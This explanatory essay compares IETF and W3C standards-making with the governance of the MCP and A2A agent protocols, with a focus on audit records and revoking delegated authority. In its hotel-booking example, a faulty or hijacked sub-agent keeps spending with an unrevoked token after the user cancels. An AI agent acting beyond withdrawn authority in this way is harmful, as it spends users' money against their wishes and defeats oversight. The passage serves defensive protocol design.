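# What internet standards-making can teach the designers of AI agent protocols

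## Agent protocols, standards bodies, and what auditability and revocability mean

An agent protocol is a shared format and set of rules that AI agents use to reach tools, services or other agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or organization, such as searching for flights, editing a company's files or paying a bill. Without a common protocol, developers have to write connecting code for every pair of products. The two best-known agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent hand a task to another.

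Companies wrote both protocols, whereas many of the internet's older protocols came from standards bodies, chiefly the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Those bodies have spent decades arguing about who may watch traffic, how to withdraw trust from someone who has abused it, and what to do about companies that ignore a standard. Agents that spend money and act on people's accounts revive these arguments, which concern two properties, auditability and revocability. Auditability means that someone outside an interaction can later establish who did what, and on whose authority. Revocability means that authority can be withdrawn before it expires, with effect at every party that relies on it. The older bodies' record is evidence about which ways of making a standard tend to produce these properties, though most of it comes from protocols built for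 people and ordinary programs.

### A tool call in MCP

In MCP, the AI application contains a client, which communicates with a server, a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, illustrates the exchange with a weather lookup. The client sends a request named `tools/list`. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name (here `get_weather`), a description in ordinary English and a schema, a machine-readable definition of the inputs the tool accepts. The client passes this list to the model.

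Suppose the user now asks about New York. The model chooses the tool and the argument "New York", and the client sends both to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the lookup and returns a short text (72°F, partly cloudy) with an error flag. The client gives the text to the model, which writes the reply. If the server requires more input from the user during the call, such as a confirmation, it returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer.

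A payment tool works the same way, with an amount and a payee in place of the city. The server can add annotations to a tool's entry in the list to describe how the tool behaves, which could help a client tell a harmless lookup from a call that spends money. But annotations are optional, and a client has to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts. Under the specification, a person SHOULD always be able to deny a tool call. The capitals mark normative text, the parts of a specification that bind implementers. MUST is an absolute requirement, while SHOULD lets an implementer depart from the rule for a good reason.

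Before July 2026, an MCP connection opened with a handshake, and a session identifier could tie later requests together. The maintainers removed both so that any of a provider's machines can answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities. With no session to close, a server has to cut a client off by refusing each request based on the credentials that come with it.

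### A task handover in A2A

A2A assumes that the remote agent belongs to someone else and does not expose its tools, memory or plan to the client. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), treats this as the whole difference from MCP. It adds that one agent will often use both protocols, accepting a task over A2A and then calling MCP servers to complete it.

The handover begins with an agent card, a file that the remote agent's operator publishes at a fixed address on its website. The card lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how a client must identify itself. The client fetches the card, obtains the necessary credentials outside the protocol, and sends a message. In an example from the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the message is "Book me a flight". The remote agent opens a task with its own identifier and returns it marked as needing input, with a question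 about the route. The client replies under the same identifier that the flight is from San Francisco to New York. Work continues until the task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The client can follow the task by checking it repeatedly, keeping a stream open, or registering an address to which the remote agent sends updates. Any output, such as a ticket, comes back attached to the task.

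A task can also pause because the remote agent lacks permission for some step. The client may then supply the permission or, if it is an agent working for another client, pass the request to that client, and the request may eventually reach a human. A client can ask to cancel a task at any time, but according to the specification "success is not guaranteed", since the task may already have finished or reached a stage that the remote agent cannot undo.

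### Who wrote the protocols and who holds them

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built MCP for its own teams and released it in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source software projects. By then, more than 10,000 MCP servers were public, according to the founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Growth has not slowed. In July 2026 the maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across the main MCP software kits.

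A2A reached the same foundation by a slightly longer route. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged a competing protocol into it in August, and the first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the Agentic AI Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026), so one organization now holds both protocols. The foundation then had more than 250 members by its own count, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its top-tier founding members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

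The foundation defends this arrangement by arguing that direct competitors will build on a protocol only if none of them controls it. That is a reasonable argument about ownership, but the people who bear the risk of an agent's mistakes, such as users, banks and small merchants, may still have no influence on what the protocols require.

### The IETF and the W3C

The IETF, founded in 1986, has no members. Anyone can take part by joining a mailing list, and participants speak as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Over 7,000 people a year write documents, join the discussions or attend a meeting, according to the IETF. New work usually starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post and that has no formal status. A chartered working group with its own public mailing list may then adopt and revise the draft. The group decides by rough consensus, which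 means that every objection needs an answer but not everyone has to be satisfied. The finished text appears as an RFC, a numbered document in a permanent series. RFCs define many of the protocols that the web and email use, including TLS, the encryption indicated by the padlock in a browser.

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C in 1994. Its members are organizations, of which there were 335 in January 2026, according to W3C's *Who we are*. About 3,000 people sit in its working groups, and it has a staff of around 50. It publishes web standards, called Recommendations, including the style rules that control how pages look.

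Neither body can make anyone adopt its work, and nobody can fine a company for violating a requirement marked MUST. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do a thing, for those who want to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate or police its use. Nottingham, a veteran of both organizations, records that IETF participants have a stock reply, "There are no standards police," for newcomers who expect enforcement.

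In practice, a company has little choice but to follow a standard once everyone it wants to communicate with expects it, as Nottingham also points out. This pressure is stronger where an enforcing party can refuse to deal with systems that do not comply. A browser maker can block a website with a bad certificate, and a regulator can keep a product off a market. A rule on audit or revocation that costs money to follow and brings the implementer no customers will probably need such a party to enforce it.

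MCP and A2A already build on much of the IETF's work. Both run over HTTP, the web's basic request format. A2A takes its definitions of MUST and SHOULD, and its format for signing agent cards, from RFCs. The July 2026 version of MCP adopted a check, also from an RFC, that stops a client from confusing one login service with another. The protocols borrow most from the IETF in how agents prove that they have permission.

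### What an access token is

An access token is a credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. The usual way to get one is OAuth, an IETF framework that allows a person to give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The person signs in at an authorization server, a login service that the account provider trusts, and approves the request. The server then issues a token, which the program attaches to every request it makes. The token has a scope, the list of things it permits, and usually an expiry time. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a stolen token works until it expires or the service starts refusing it. Scopes can be narrow or very broad. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference for Google's own A2A service, even a request to cancel a task needs a token with one of two scopes, one of which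 covers Google's cloud services in general.

### A trip, a hotel and a cancellation

Take a user who asks a travel agent (the software kind) for a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel. The travel agent books the flight itself and delegates the room to a hotel sub-agent that another company runs. The sub-agent calls a payment tool. Authority has now passed along a delegation chain, the sequence of parties from the user down to the tool:

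| Step | What passes | Likely carrier | Who can keep a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to travel agent | "Book the trip, at most €900" | The travel company's own app | User, travel company |
| Travel agent to hotel sub-agent | A task: three nights, at most €400 | A2A | Travel company, hotel agent's operator |
| Hotel sub-agent to payment tool | Payee, amount, access token | MCP | Hotel agent's operator, payment company |

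Then the user's plans change. A friend in Lisbon has a spare room, so the user cancels the hotel and keeps the flight.

IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) describes a chatbot that reserves a restaurant table through another company's agent. This raises the questions of how the second agent gets the user's credentials, how the user can limit what that agent learns, and who confirms a payment. The author sees little need to standardize communication between user and agent, which differs from product to product, but a real need to standardize it between agents of different organizations. For payments, Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with a separate authorization protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol.

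A system passes the audit test if an outsider can later show who authorized the payment, using records that the actor could not alter. Suppose a €400 charge appears on the user's card and the user complains to the bank. The payment company's log shows that a request arrived with a valid token, but it may not show whether the user approved this hotel at this price, because any approval would have happened two steps earlier. The travel company can show what it asked for, but A2A doesn't let it see what the sub-agent did next. Only the hotel agent's operator has a log that covers both the task and the payment call, and it also has the most reason to edit that log. The bank therefore has to rely on partial accounts from companies that each have money at stake.

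A system passes if some record ties the user's approval to that particular payment and cannot be altered or deleted by the party it might implicate. The user's device could sign a statement that names the hotel and the maximum price, and the payment company could keep a copy. Or the parties could use a log run by someone else that lets them add entries but not change them. A signature alone is not enough, because it exposes changes to a document but does not stop the holder from deleting it. Keeping these records sacrifices some privacy, because the payment company learns more about the trip when a record includes more evidence for the bank.

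The revocation test asks how long after the cancellation the sub-agent can still spend. If the user cancels at time *t*<sub>c</sub>, and the payment tool begins to refuse the sub-agent at time *t*<sub>r</sub>, the answer is the window

*W* = *t*<sub>r</sub> − *t*<sub>c</sub>

If the sub-agent can spend through several services, the slowest one to cut it off determines *W*. Suppose the sub-agent received a one-hour token at 10:05 and the user canceled at 10:20. The travel agent immediately passes the cancellation on over A2A, and a sub-agent that is working correctly stops. But canceling the task does not revoke the token. If nobody notifies the payment tool, and it checks only whether the token is genuine and unexpired, a faulty or hijacked sub-agent can keep spending until 11:05, and *W* is 45 minutes. If the tool checks with the authorization server every five minutes that the token is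 still valid, *W* falls to about five minutes, plus the time the cancellation takes to reach that server. An acknowledgment from the sub-agent does not mark the end of *W*, because the sub-agent itself may be faulty or hijacked. Whether a payment made before 10:20 can be refunded depends on the hotel's policy.

The test is harder because the user wants to keep the flight. If the travel agent passed its own token to the sub-agent, the only way to stop the hotel booking is to withdraw that token, which the flight also depends on. Canceling one branch requires a separate credential for that branch and a party that knows which credential belongs to which task. Short windows also have drawbacks. A tool that checks with the authorization server before every payment delays each one, stops working when the server is down, and reveals every purchase to the server's operator.

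## What the written rules of each process require

In the hotel example, canceling the task left the sub-agent's token working. Suppose an engineer at a bank finds this flaw in a proposed specification whose authors are content with it. The engineer's employer belongs to no standards body, and the engineer has never attended a meeting. Whether the objection changes anything depends on the rules of whoever is writing the specification, which differ a good deal.

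### The IETF

*The Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026; Bradner, 1996) laid down the IETF's basic rules. A draft successor with the same title (Salz and Bradner, 2026) mostly combines those rules and their later amendments into one text.

Work normally begins with a charter, which defines what a working group may write about. The group's draft has to stay public for at least two weeks before the group can recommend it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which consists mainly of the area directors who supervise the working groups. The steering group then announces a last call to the whole IETF, during which anyone may comment. The last call lasts at least two weeks, or at least four if no working group recommended the draft. The steering group can approve the draft, send it back or publish it at a different level from the one requested. It may not publish anything as an IETF document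 without IETF consensus.

The bank's engineer can therefore object twice, on the working group's mailing list and again at last call. How much the objection counts depends on the rule of rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282; Resnick, 2014) explains that the IETF is not supposed to run on majority rule. Suppose a hundred people support the draft and five share the engineer's worry. If the hundred only repeat that they want to publish, the chair cannot declare rough consensus, because nobody has addressed the objection.

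They could show that the objection is mistaken, for instance because the payment tool learns of cancellations another way. Or they could admit the flaw and explain why it is tolerable, perhaps because the tokens last only two minutes. Either way, the chair may go ahead with all five still opposed. Voting would make little sense in a body without members, since a company could win any vote by asking fifty employees to join the mailing list.

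Some IETF participants dispute this reading. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a critique of Resnick's draft of RFC 7282, objected that the draft was changing IETF practice while appearing to clarify it. The review cited the working-group guidelines, under which the dominant view should generally prevail. Dominance there means a general sense of agreement, not volume or persistence. RFC 7282 is also only informational, so it does not bind any chair.

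An engineer who gets no proper answer can appeal, even without having taken part in the working group. The engineer must argue that the group did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to put the result in significant jeopardy. The complaint goes to the group's chair, then to the area director, the whole steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee that oversees the IETF's architecture and process. According to IAB's *Appeals* page, the board can annul a steering-group decision but cannot replace it with its own. An appeal must include the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought, and must be filed within two months of the decision becoming public (IAB, 2026). The bodies that hear appeals have no fixed deadline. Salz and Bradner ask only for an answer within a "reasonable" time, a word they deliberately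 leave undefined, so a company with a product to ship may not wait for the outcome.

Every RFC must also have a section on security. RFC 3552 (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) requires authors to explain which attacks their protocol resists, which it does not, and which they left out of scope and why. They must consider at least eavesdropping, the replaying of old messages, and messages being inserted, deleted or altered in transit. Its threat model assumes that an attacker has almost complete control of the network, but generally that the computers at each end have not been compromised. That second assumption suits agent protocols badly because a hijacked hotel sub-agent is itself one of the ends, so authors could follow RFC 3552 closely and never discuss it.

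The requirement to include a security section is easy to meet. In Salz and Bradner's own draft, that section is one sentence stating that the memo does not discuss security. This is reasonable for a document about procedure, but it shows that the rule only requires the section to exist and leaves reviewers to judge the quality of its contents.

The IETF's privacy guidance is weaker. RFC 6973, by Cooper and colleagues (2013), lists questions for authors to consider, such as which identifiers a protocol exposes and to whom, but does not require a privacy section. In RFC 8890 (2020), published by the IAB, Nottingham asks the IETF to favor end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. This would help the bank's engineer, because a late cancellation harms the user. It is less useful for audit, where a user's interest in having evidence conflicts with their own interest in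 privacy.

A specification can usually become a Proposed Standard, the IETF's entry level, without being implemented, despite the organization's reputation for valuing running code. The steering group may require implementation experience if a specification affects the internet's core protocols or could significantly affect how the network operates. Only the higher level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together, as well as wide deployment. To retire a standard, the steering group marks it Historic after another last call. The old text stays available, and nobody has to remove existing implementations.

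An IETF working group may take over and develop an outside specification, such as MCP or A2A, only if the original developer hands over control of changes.

### The W3C

Member organizations have formal powers at the W3C that nobody has at the IETF. Their representatives form the Advisory Committee, which reviews charters and specifications, and the membership agreement binds members to the process document (W3C, 2023). But under the 2023 process document, any individual, member or not, may file a formal objection to almost any decision. To file one, the bank's engineer would have to identify the decision, summarize the problem and give reasons, and should also propose a change that would resolve the objection.

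W3C staff then try to broker an agreement. If they fail, they must start forming a council within 90 days of the filing, and it should convene within another 45 days. Its members come from the Advisory Board, which looks after the process, and the Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the web's overall design. The council upholds or overrules the objection, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority. If two members with the same employer vote the same way, their votes count as one. The council's report must give reasons, which should address each of the objector's arguments, and must include any minority opinion. It must not reveal who took which side.

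A specification cannot advance until the W3C has addressed the formal objections to its content. One outsider can therefore hold up a standard for months, but not indefinitely, and the objector has to make the case. W3C's guidance on formal objections warns that someone who files a vague complaint ("this is bad for privacy") should not expect the council to research whether it is true. This favors objectors with technical evidence, such as an engineer who can show a token working 45 minutes after a cancellation, and a consumer group with a justified worry but no engineer might fail to persuade the council.

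Only members can appeal a council decision. If 5% of the Advisory Committee supports an appeal, the whole committee votes on the decision. The council can decide without full deliberation. According to W3C's record of past rulings, objections to the charters of its privacy and web payments groups ended in a "unanimous short circuit", in which every potential council member who had not given up their seat adopted the staff's recommendation.

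Compulsory review is broader at the W3C than at the IETF. A working group has to show that its specification has had wide review. The process does not define wide review precisely, but it requires adequate notice to everyone with a stake in the web, including the general public. In practice this includes horizontal review, in which specialist groups check specifications from across the W3C for security, privacy, accessibility and support for different languages. *Building it in vs. Bolting it on* (Atkinson and Fischer, 2025) guides authors through the accessibility part. The reviewers can't rewrite a specification, but the working group is expected to respond formally to their substantive comments.

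The group also has to demonstrate adequate implementation experience. W3C charters commonly ask for two independent implementations of every feature, a stricter test than the IETF's for a Proposed Standard. According to W3C (2025), the current process, which took effect in August 2025, merges two late stages into one but keeps the requirements for a final Recommendation. It also adjusts details of the council procedure and adds a phase for settling disputes over a charter before members review it. Daoust (2025) explains in *Process 2025* that the W3C wanted to catch comments that arrive when everyone else has agreed.

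### MCP

MCP's rules are much newer and let fewer people make decisions. The maintainers introduced them in July 2025, with a proposal system modeled on those of the programming languages Python and Rust (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Any change to the protocol's features or message formats now needs a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a working group to sponsor the proposal and the author to build a prototype that reviewers can run. The Core Maintainers, currently six people, meet every two weeks to accept proposals, reject them, or return them with written feedback. They consider the prototype, the proposal's benefit, community support, and how well the proposal fits the project's roadmap and design principles.

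Two Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers and can veto any decision. Model Context Protocol's governance document gives their role the old open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life" and says they should explain their reasoning in public. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve them. No seats are reserved for companies, and maintainers serve without fixed terms. The maintainers keep the core group small to preserve what the protocol's description of the role calls a coherent technical vision.

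The bank's engineer could comment on an MCP proposal or join a working group's call, as anyone can, but would have few other rights. Inside a group, a proposal passes if nobody objects within five days, or ten for significant matters. A member can block it with a documented objection that offers an alternative or explains what would resolve the problem. But membership takes three months of sustained contributions and a nomination, and the leads and senior maintainers can refuse it. A block leads to a vote, which a simple majority wins on routine matters (Model Context Protocol's rules for working groups). A majority can outvote objectors without answering them, because the guidelines require a proposal's author to record objections but not to reply to each one. If the Lead Maintainers side with the majority, the governance document names no higher body to appeal to.

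MCP's requirements for code are stricter than the IETF's initial ones. A proposal that changes observable protocol behavior cannot become final until a shared test suite includes a scenario for it and the reference implementation passes. Anyone may write the scenario, but the proposal's sponsor has to confirm that each MUST and SHOULD has either a check or a documented reason for not having one. Writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, Jones (2026) argues in *MCP Is Growing Up* that without such tests, a standard can slowly become tied to whatever the largest implementation does.

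The tests may help revocability more than auditability. A tester can withdraw a credential, send a request and see whether the server refuses it. But tests are required only for observable behavior, and a server that keeps a required log may send the tester the same messages as one that doesn't.

Every proposal must also state its security implications, or state that it has none, but the guidelines do not require a separate security reviewer to approve that statement.

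The process for removing features was informal until 2026. The maintainers added batching, which let a client send several requests in one message, in March 2025 and deleted it that June without a warning period. Under the deprecation policy in SEP-2596 (Model Context Protocol), a feature must now be marked as deprecated for at least twelve months before the Core Maintainers can remove it. The minimum falls to ninety days if a flaw can't be fixed in place and either attackers are already exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it. Removal after the waiting period needs no further proposal, although Jones had told developers in May 2026 that it would need one.

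The policy makes the specification more predictable for developers. For users, it also means that a feature attackers are exploiting can stay in the specification for three months, and software kits may support it for longer. The policy doesn't cover every removal. According to the software company Zuplo, the July 2026 release removed sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first. The official list of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still recorded no removals under the policy.

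### A2A and the foundation's board

A technical steering committee runs A2A, and its seats go to company representatives. When IBM merged its own protocol into A2A, an IBM representative joined those from Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow on the committee. The difference from MCP may be smaller than it looks, because MCP's maintainers also have employers. Model Context Protocol (2026), for example, announced a new Core Maintainer from Amazon Web Services. Still, all eight companies on the A2A committee sell software or cloud services, and none is there to represent banks or consumers.

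The Agentic AI Foundation now holds both protocols, but its board does not hear appeals in technical disputes. When MCP joined, the maintainers explained that the board would decide on budgets, investments, new members and new projects, while each project would keep control of its technical direction. The Linux Foundation does have some say over how MCP governs itself, because its subsidiary LF Projects must approve any amendment to the governance rules.

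### The four processes compared

A dash marks a point left out of the comparison.

| | IETF | W3C | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Anyone, at last call or on appeal | Anyone, by formal objection | Anyone may comment; working-group members may block | Anyone may comment in the public repository |
| Who must answer | The working group; on appeal, its chair, the area director, the steering group and the IAB in turn | W3C staff, then a council | The author records objections; Core Maintainers give feedback on proposals they return | – |
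| Who decides | Steering group | W3C staff after member review; a council on objections | Core Maintainers, subject to a Lead Maintainer's veto | Technical steering committee |
| Compulsory review | Last call; security section in every RFC | Wide review, including security, privacy and accessibility; member review | Core Maintainer review; security section in every proposal | – |
| Code needed first | Usually none for a Proposed Standard; two independent implementations for an Internet Standard | Adequate implementation experience | Prototype before acceptance; reference implementation and usually a conformance test before final status | – |
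| How changes are undone | A new RFC or Historic status, after a last call | A council ruling or member appeal; the W3C can also rescind a Recommendation | Deprecation for at least twelve months (ninety days in an emergency), then removal | – |

### Features worth testing

Practice can differ greatly from the written rules. Resnick wrote RFC 7282 partly because more and more of the IETF's actions had become "indistinguishable from voting", and he adds that many chairs had little experience of leading large volunteer groups. Comparing the written rules can therefore only suggest which features might lead to auditable and revocable protocols. Six features seem worth checking against what happened to real protocols, though their effects are hard to separate because a process often has several of them.

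- Outsiders who can block. Banks, merchants and users bear the cost of a bad payment but seldom write protocols, and the power to hold up a specification gives its authors a reason to listen to them. A company that profits from delay, or from weak records, can use the same power. The authors can also take their work to a body with fewer obstacles, as Anthropic and Google could have done with MCP and A2A had they started at the IETF.
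- Compulsory security review. It makes someone look for flaws before millions of copies of the software exist, when changes are still cheap. But a review follows its threat model, and one that assumes sound endpoints can miss a hijacked agent. Security reviewers may also oppose audit features, because a detailed log is one more thing for an attacker to steal.
- Written answers to objections. If a group has to explain in public why a canceled agent can keep spending, it may decide to fix the problem instead. The explanation also gives regulators and later designers something to work with. On the other hand, "out of scope" is an answer too, and it leaves the window as long as before.
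- Independent implementations. A second team tends to discover what the first took for granted, such as who was supposed to tell the payment tool about the cancellation. However, both teams may build only the parts their customers want and leave optional revocation features untested. Waiting for the second team also takes time, during which companies may deploy something else.
- Stable versions. A bank can't build lasting audit tools on a record format that keeps changing, and a revocation service has to work with software of different ages. MCP's maintainers now plan a release every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol's release schedule). But stability protects bad features along with good ones, and a protocol without revocation becomes harder to repair as more products depend on it.
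- An enforcing party. It can make companies follow audit and revocation rules that they would otherwise skip. But none of the four sets of rules creates such a party, so it has to come from outside, and it will have interests of its own. A browser maker or a large payment company might enforce only the rules that suit its business, or demand access to records that users would prefer to keep private.

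## Statistical studies of how standards get made and adopted

The IETF publishes its drafts, mailing list archives and meeting records, so researchers can measure how long a standard took and see who argued about it and sometimes whether anyone used it. Both speed and use matter to the bank's engineer. If objections cause long delays, a company in a hurry may take its protocol elsewhere, and a protocol with excellent revocation protects nobody if nobody uses it.

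### Commercial interest and delay

The IETF slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) links the slowdown to conflicts over who would profit from each standard. Microsoft and AOL, for example, both sent proposals to an IETF group on instant messaging while they were fighting over that market. In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a technology and only one can win. Everyone gains from a better standard, but the winner gains more, for instance by avoiding a redesign or collecting license fees. The losers therefore have a reason to hold out longer than the search for better technology justifies, unless the winner can satisfy them with a concession that takes little from its own gains.

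Researchers cannot observe a conflict of interest directly, so Simcoe uses a proxy that the 2010 manuscript calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. It is the percentage of email domains on a working group's list that belonged to dot-com or dot-net organizations in the year before a draft first appeared. More companies tend to join a group when its technology is close to market, and a decision can then disrupt a company's product plans.

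A group can also be slow because its chair is slow or its subject is hard. To allow for this, Simcoe compares standards with informational and experimental RFCs, which go through the same publication process, often in the same working group. They carry no IETF endorsement, so companies have less reason to fight over them. In simplified form, the regression is

*T* = α*S* + β*C* + τ(*S* × *C*) + controls

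*T* is the number of days from a document's first version to its last, *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other RFC, and *C* is the commercial share in percentage points. For RFCs that aren't standards, β is the change in days per percentage point of *C*, and τ is the additional change for standards.

Across 1,166 RFCs, each percentage-point increase in commercial participation was associated with 7.8 more days of deliberation, with a standard error of 1.9. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of extra deliberation. The average standard took a little over two years.

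The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The eight-month estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. The other RFCs took less time as commercial share rose (β was −3.3), so the time standards took grew by only 4.5 days per point, or about four and a half months in all. The eight-month figure is right only if standards would otherwise have sped up too. Simcoe's other estimates of τ range from 5.4 days, when comparing documents within the same working group, to an imprecise 12.3 days, after correcting for authors who move disputed drafts off the standards track.

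Outsiders seem to face longer delays. The gap in delay between standards and other RFCs was about five months wider for documents with an academic or nonprofit author. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, since they cannot offer a patent license or support for a company's proposal in another group. The finding about delays is weaker, though, and is not statistically significant in the comparison within working groups.

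The effect of commercial share was also strongest among protocols close to applications, where companies were innovating fastest. MCP and A2A are both close to applications, and competitors sell products built on them. If patterns from the 1990s still hold, an IETF working group might have taken a long time to standardize either one.

In Simcoe's model, some delay leads to better technology, and earlier drafts of the paper found that slower standards received more citations. But important standards may be both debated more and cited more, and a count of days doesn't show whether a month was spent repairing revocation or on patents.

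### Time to publication and deployment

The slowdown continued after Simcoe's data ended. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails. The median time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. RFCs did not get longer, but they went through more drafts and cited more earlier documents. The share of RFC authors who exchanged emails with over 25 others in a year also rose, from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015. McQuistin and colleagues think this extra discussion may explain the delay, though they do not test it. *RFC Evaluation 2018* (Huitema, 2021) is consistent with that explanation. It examined a random sample of 20 RFCs and traced most of the delay to the working groups, not to later review or editing.

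McQuistin and colleagues trained models to predict whether an RFC had been deployed. They used expert labels from *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (Nikkhah, Mangal and colleagues, 2017). The labels cover 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011, but only 155 of these had the necessary data on authors and emails. The researchers selected the models' features from 177 candidates, such as an RFC's page count and its authors' employers. Given one deployed RFC and one undeployed one, the best model ranks the deployed one higher about 84% of the time, compared with 62% when using only the features from the earlier study.

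Deployed RFCs were more likely to replace an older RFC, to add value to other protocols, and to be cited by other RFCs within a year. They also tended to require changes only at the two ends of a connection. RFCs that might require changes across the whole internet were less likely to be deployed. A long wait before publication did not predict that an RFC would go unused (p = 0.34). The security label had a positive coefficient but a p-value of 0.253, so a result at least this strong would occur about a quarter of the time even if security made no difference to deployment.

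With 155 cases, a moderate effect of security could easily go undetected, and some of the effects that were detected may not exist. McQuistin and colleagues count a coefficient as significant at p ≤ 0.1. Fourteen of the 48 coefficients in their fullest table meet that threshold, and about five would do so by chance alone. The sample also contains only published RFCs, which leaves out abandoned drafts and protocols that a company wrote and released by itself, as Anthropic did with MCP.

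If the result on scope is real, revocation may be hard to get adopted. To stop the hotel payment, the authorization server, the payment tool and at least one of the agents may all have to support the same mechanism, and different companies run them. Adding revocation later may be harder still. Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin (2015) found in *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* that backward compatibility was key for extensions and new versions of a protocol but not for new protocols. Designers can require revocation in the first version without breaking anything, but if they add it later, the new version has to work alongside software that doesn't support it.

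### Who takes part

Anyone may join the IETF, but the people who write RFCs increasingly work for a few large employers, even as they have spread out geographically. The figures below are from McQuistin and colleagues.

| Share of RFC authors | 2001 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 44% |
| Europe | 17% | 40% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% |
| Ten largest employers | 25.6% | 35.4% |
| Universities and similar institutions | 8.1% | 13.6% |

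Africa and South America each supplied about 0.5% of authors in 2020. Cisco employed the most authors throughout the period, with about 12% in 2020. These shares are approximate, because around 30% of authors gave no country and around 20% gave no employer.

Influence is more concentrated than authorship. *The Web We Weave*, by Khare, Karan and colleagues, built a network from who replied to whom on IETF mailing lists between 2000 and 2019. It measured influence by betweenness centrality, which is high for a person who lies on many of the shortest paths between other people. The top 10% by this measure sent about 44% of the emails and, at the peak, wrote 42% of the drafts. A participant's position in the network also helped predict whether a working group would adopt their draft, which happens to only about a fifth of drafts. But the most influential people had usually participated the longest,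 so their centrality may partly reflect experience.

The IETF has become somewhat less dependent on this core. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5% of participants would have cut the largest connected part of the network by more than half. By 2015–2019, the same cut would have required removing about 15%. But management has grown. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) reports that working-group chairs rose from 6% to 10% of active participants.

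Large companies are prominent at the W3C too. *The WebStand Project* (2010) covers 20,697 emails from W3C lists between 2002 and 2006, in which IBM, Microsoft and Oracle were the most active companies. Universities could not mobilize many people. *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) counts the representatives each member organization assigned to each W3C group. Large enterprises, especially American ones, dominated the groups on core web technology and advertising, while Japanese organizations were more active in those on connected devices. These counts show which topics an organization cares about, but not whether the groups adopt what it wants.

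Recent evidence on open-source foundations comes from their charters instead of participation data. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compares the Agentic AI Foundation with two other Linux Foundation bodies, the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Each of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-tier members appoints a director. Second-tier members share one board seat, and third-tier members have none, whereas third-tier members of the other two foundations can have up to three. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation reserves most seats on one advisory body for organizations that use its software but do not sell it, which could include banks. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee with ten randomly selected volunteers fills most senior posts.

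It is harder to say whether any of this changes the protocols. McQuistin and colleagues found that most facts about an RFC's authors, including whether they came from different companies or continents, did not predict its deployment. The participation studies are more informative about which proposals are considered.

### Security and early success

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008), written for the IAB, uses case studies, so it provides a check on the regressions that does not depend on the same data. It defines a successful protocol as one that meets its original goals and is widely used. The factors that mattered most at the start were filling a real need and benefiting early adopters before everyone else had joined. Open specifications and free code helped when rival proposals were otherwise similar. Neither good security nor good design was needed for initial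 success.

Thaler and Aboba treat six of their eight case studies as successes, and judge that only one of the six, the address-sharing method in home routers, had dealt sufficiently with its security threats. The early web sent passwords in readable form. RADIUS, a protocol for checking logins to a network, beat a competitor with better encryption, largely because its code and specification were available sooner. Their explanation is that attackers often ignore a protocol until it is popular enough to be worth attacking. They add that "many successful protocols would not pass IESG review today", referring to the steering group that approves RFCs.

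They chose the cases to illustrate factors they already had in mind, and they did the ratings themselves. Their conclusion that an open process for maintaining a specification does not matter at first fits the evidence badly, since they credit RADIUS's victory partly to its open process. Their finding on security has more support because it holds across most of their successful cases and is at least compatible with the weak result in McQuistin and colleagues' model.

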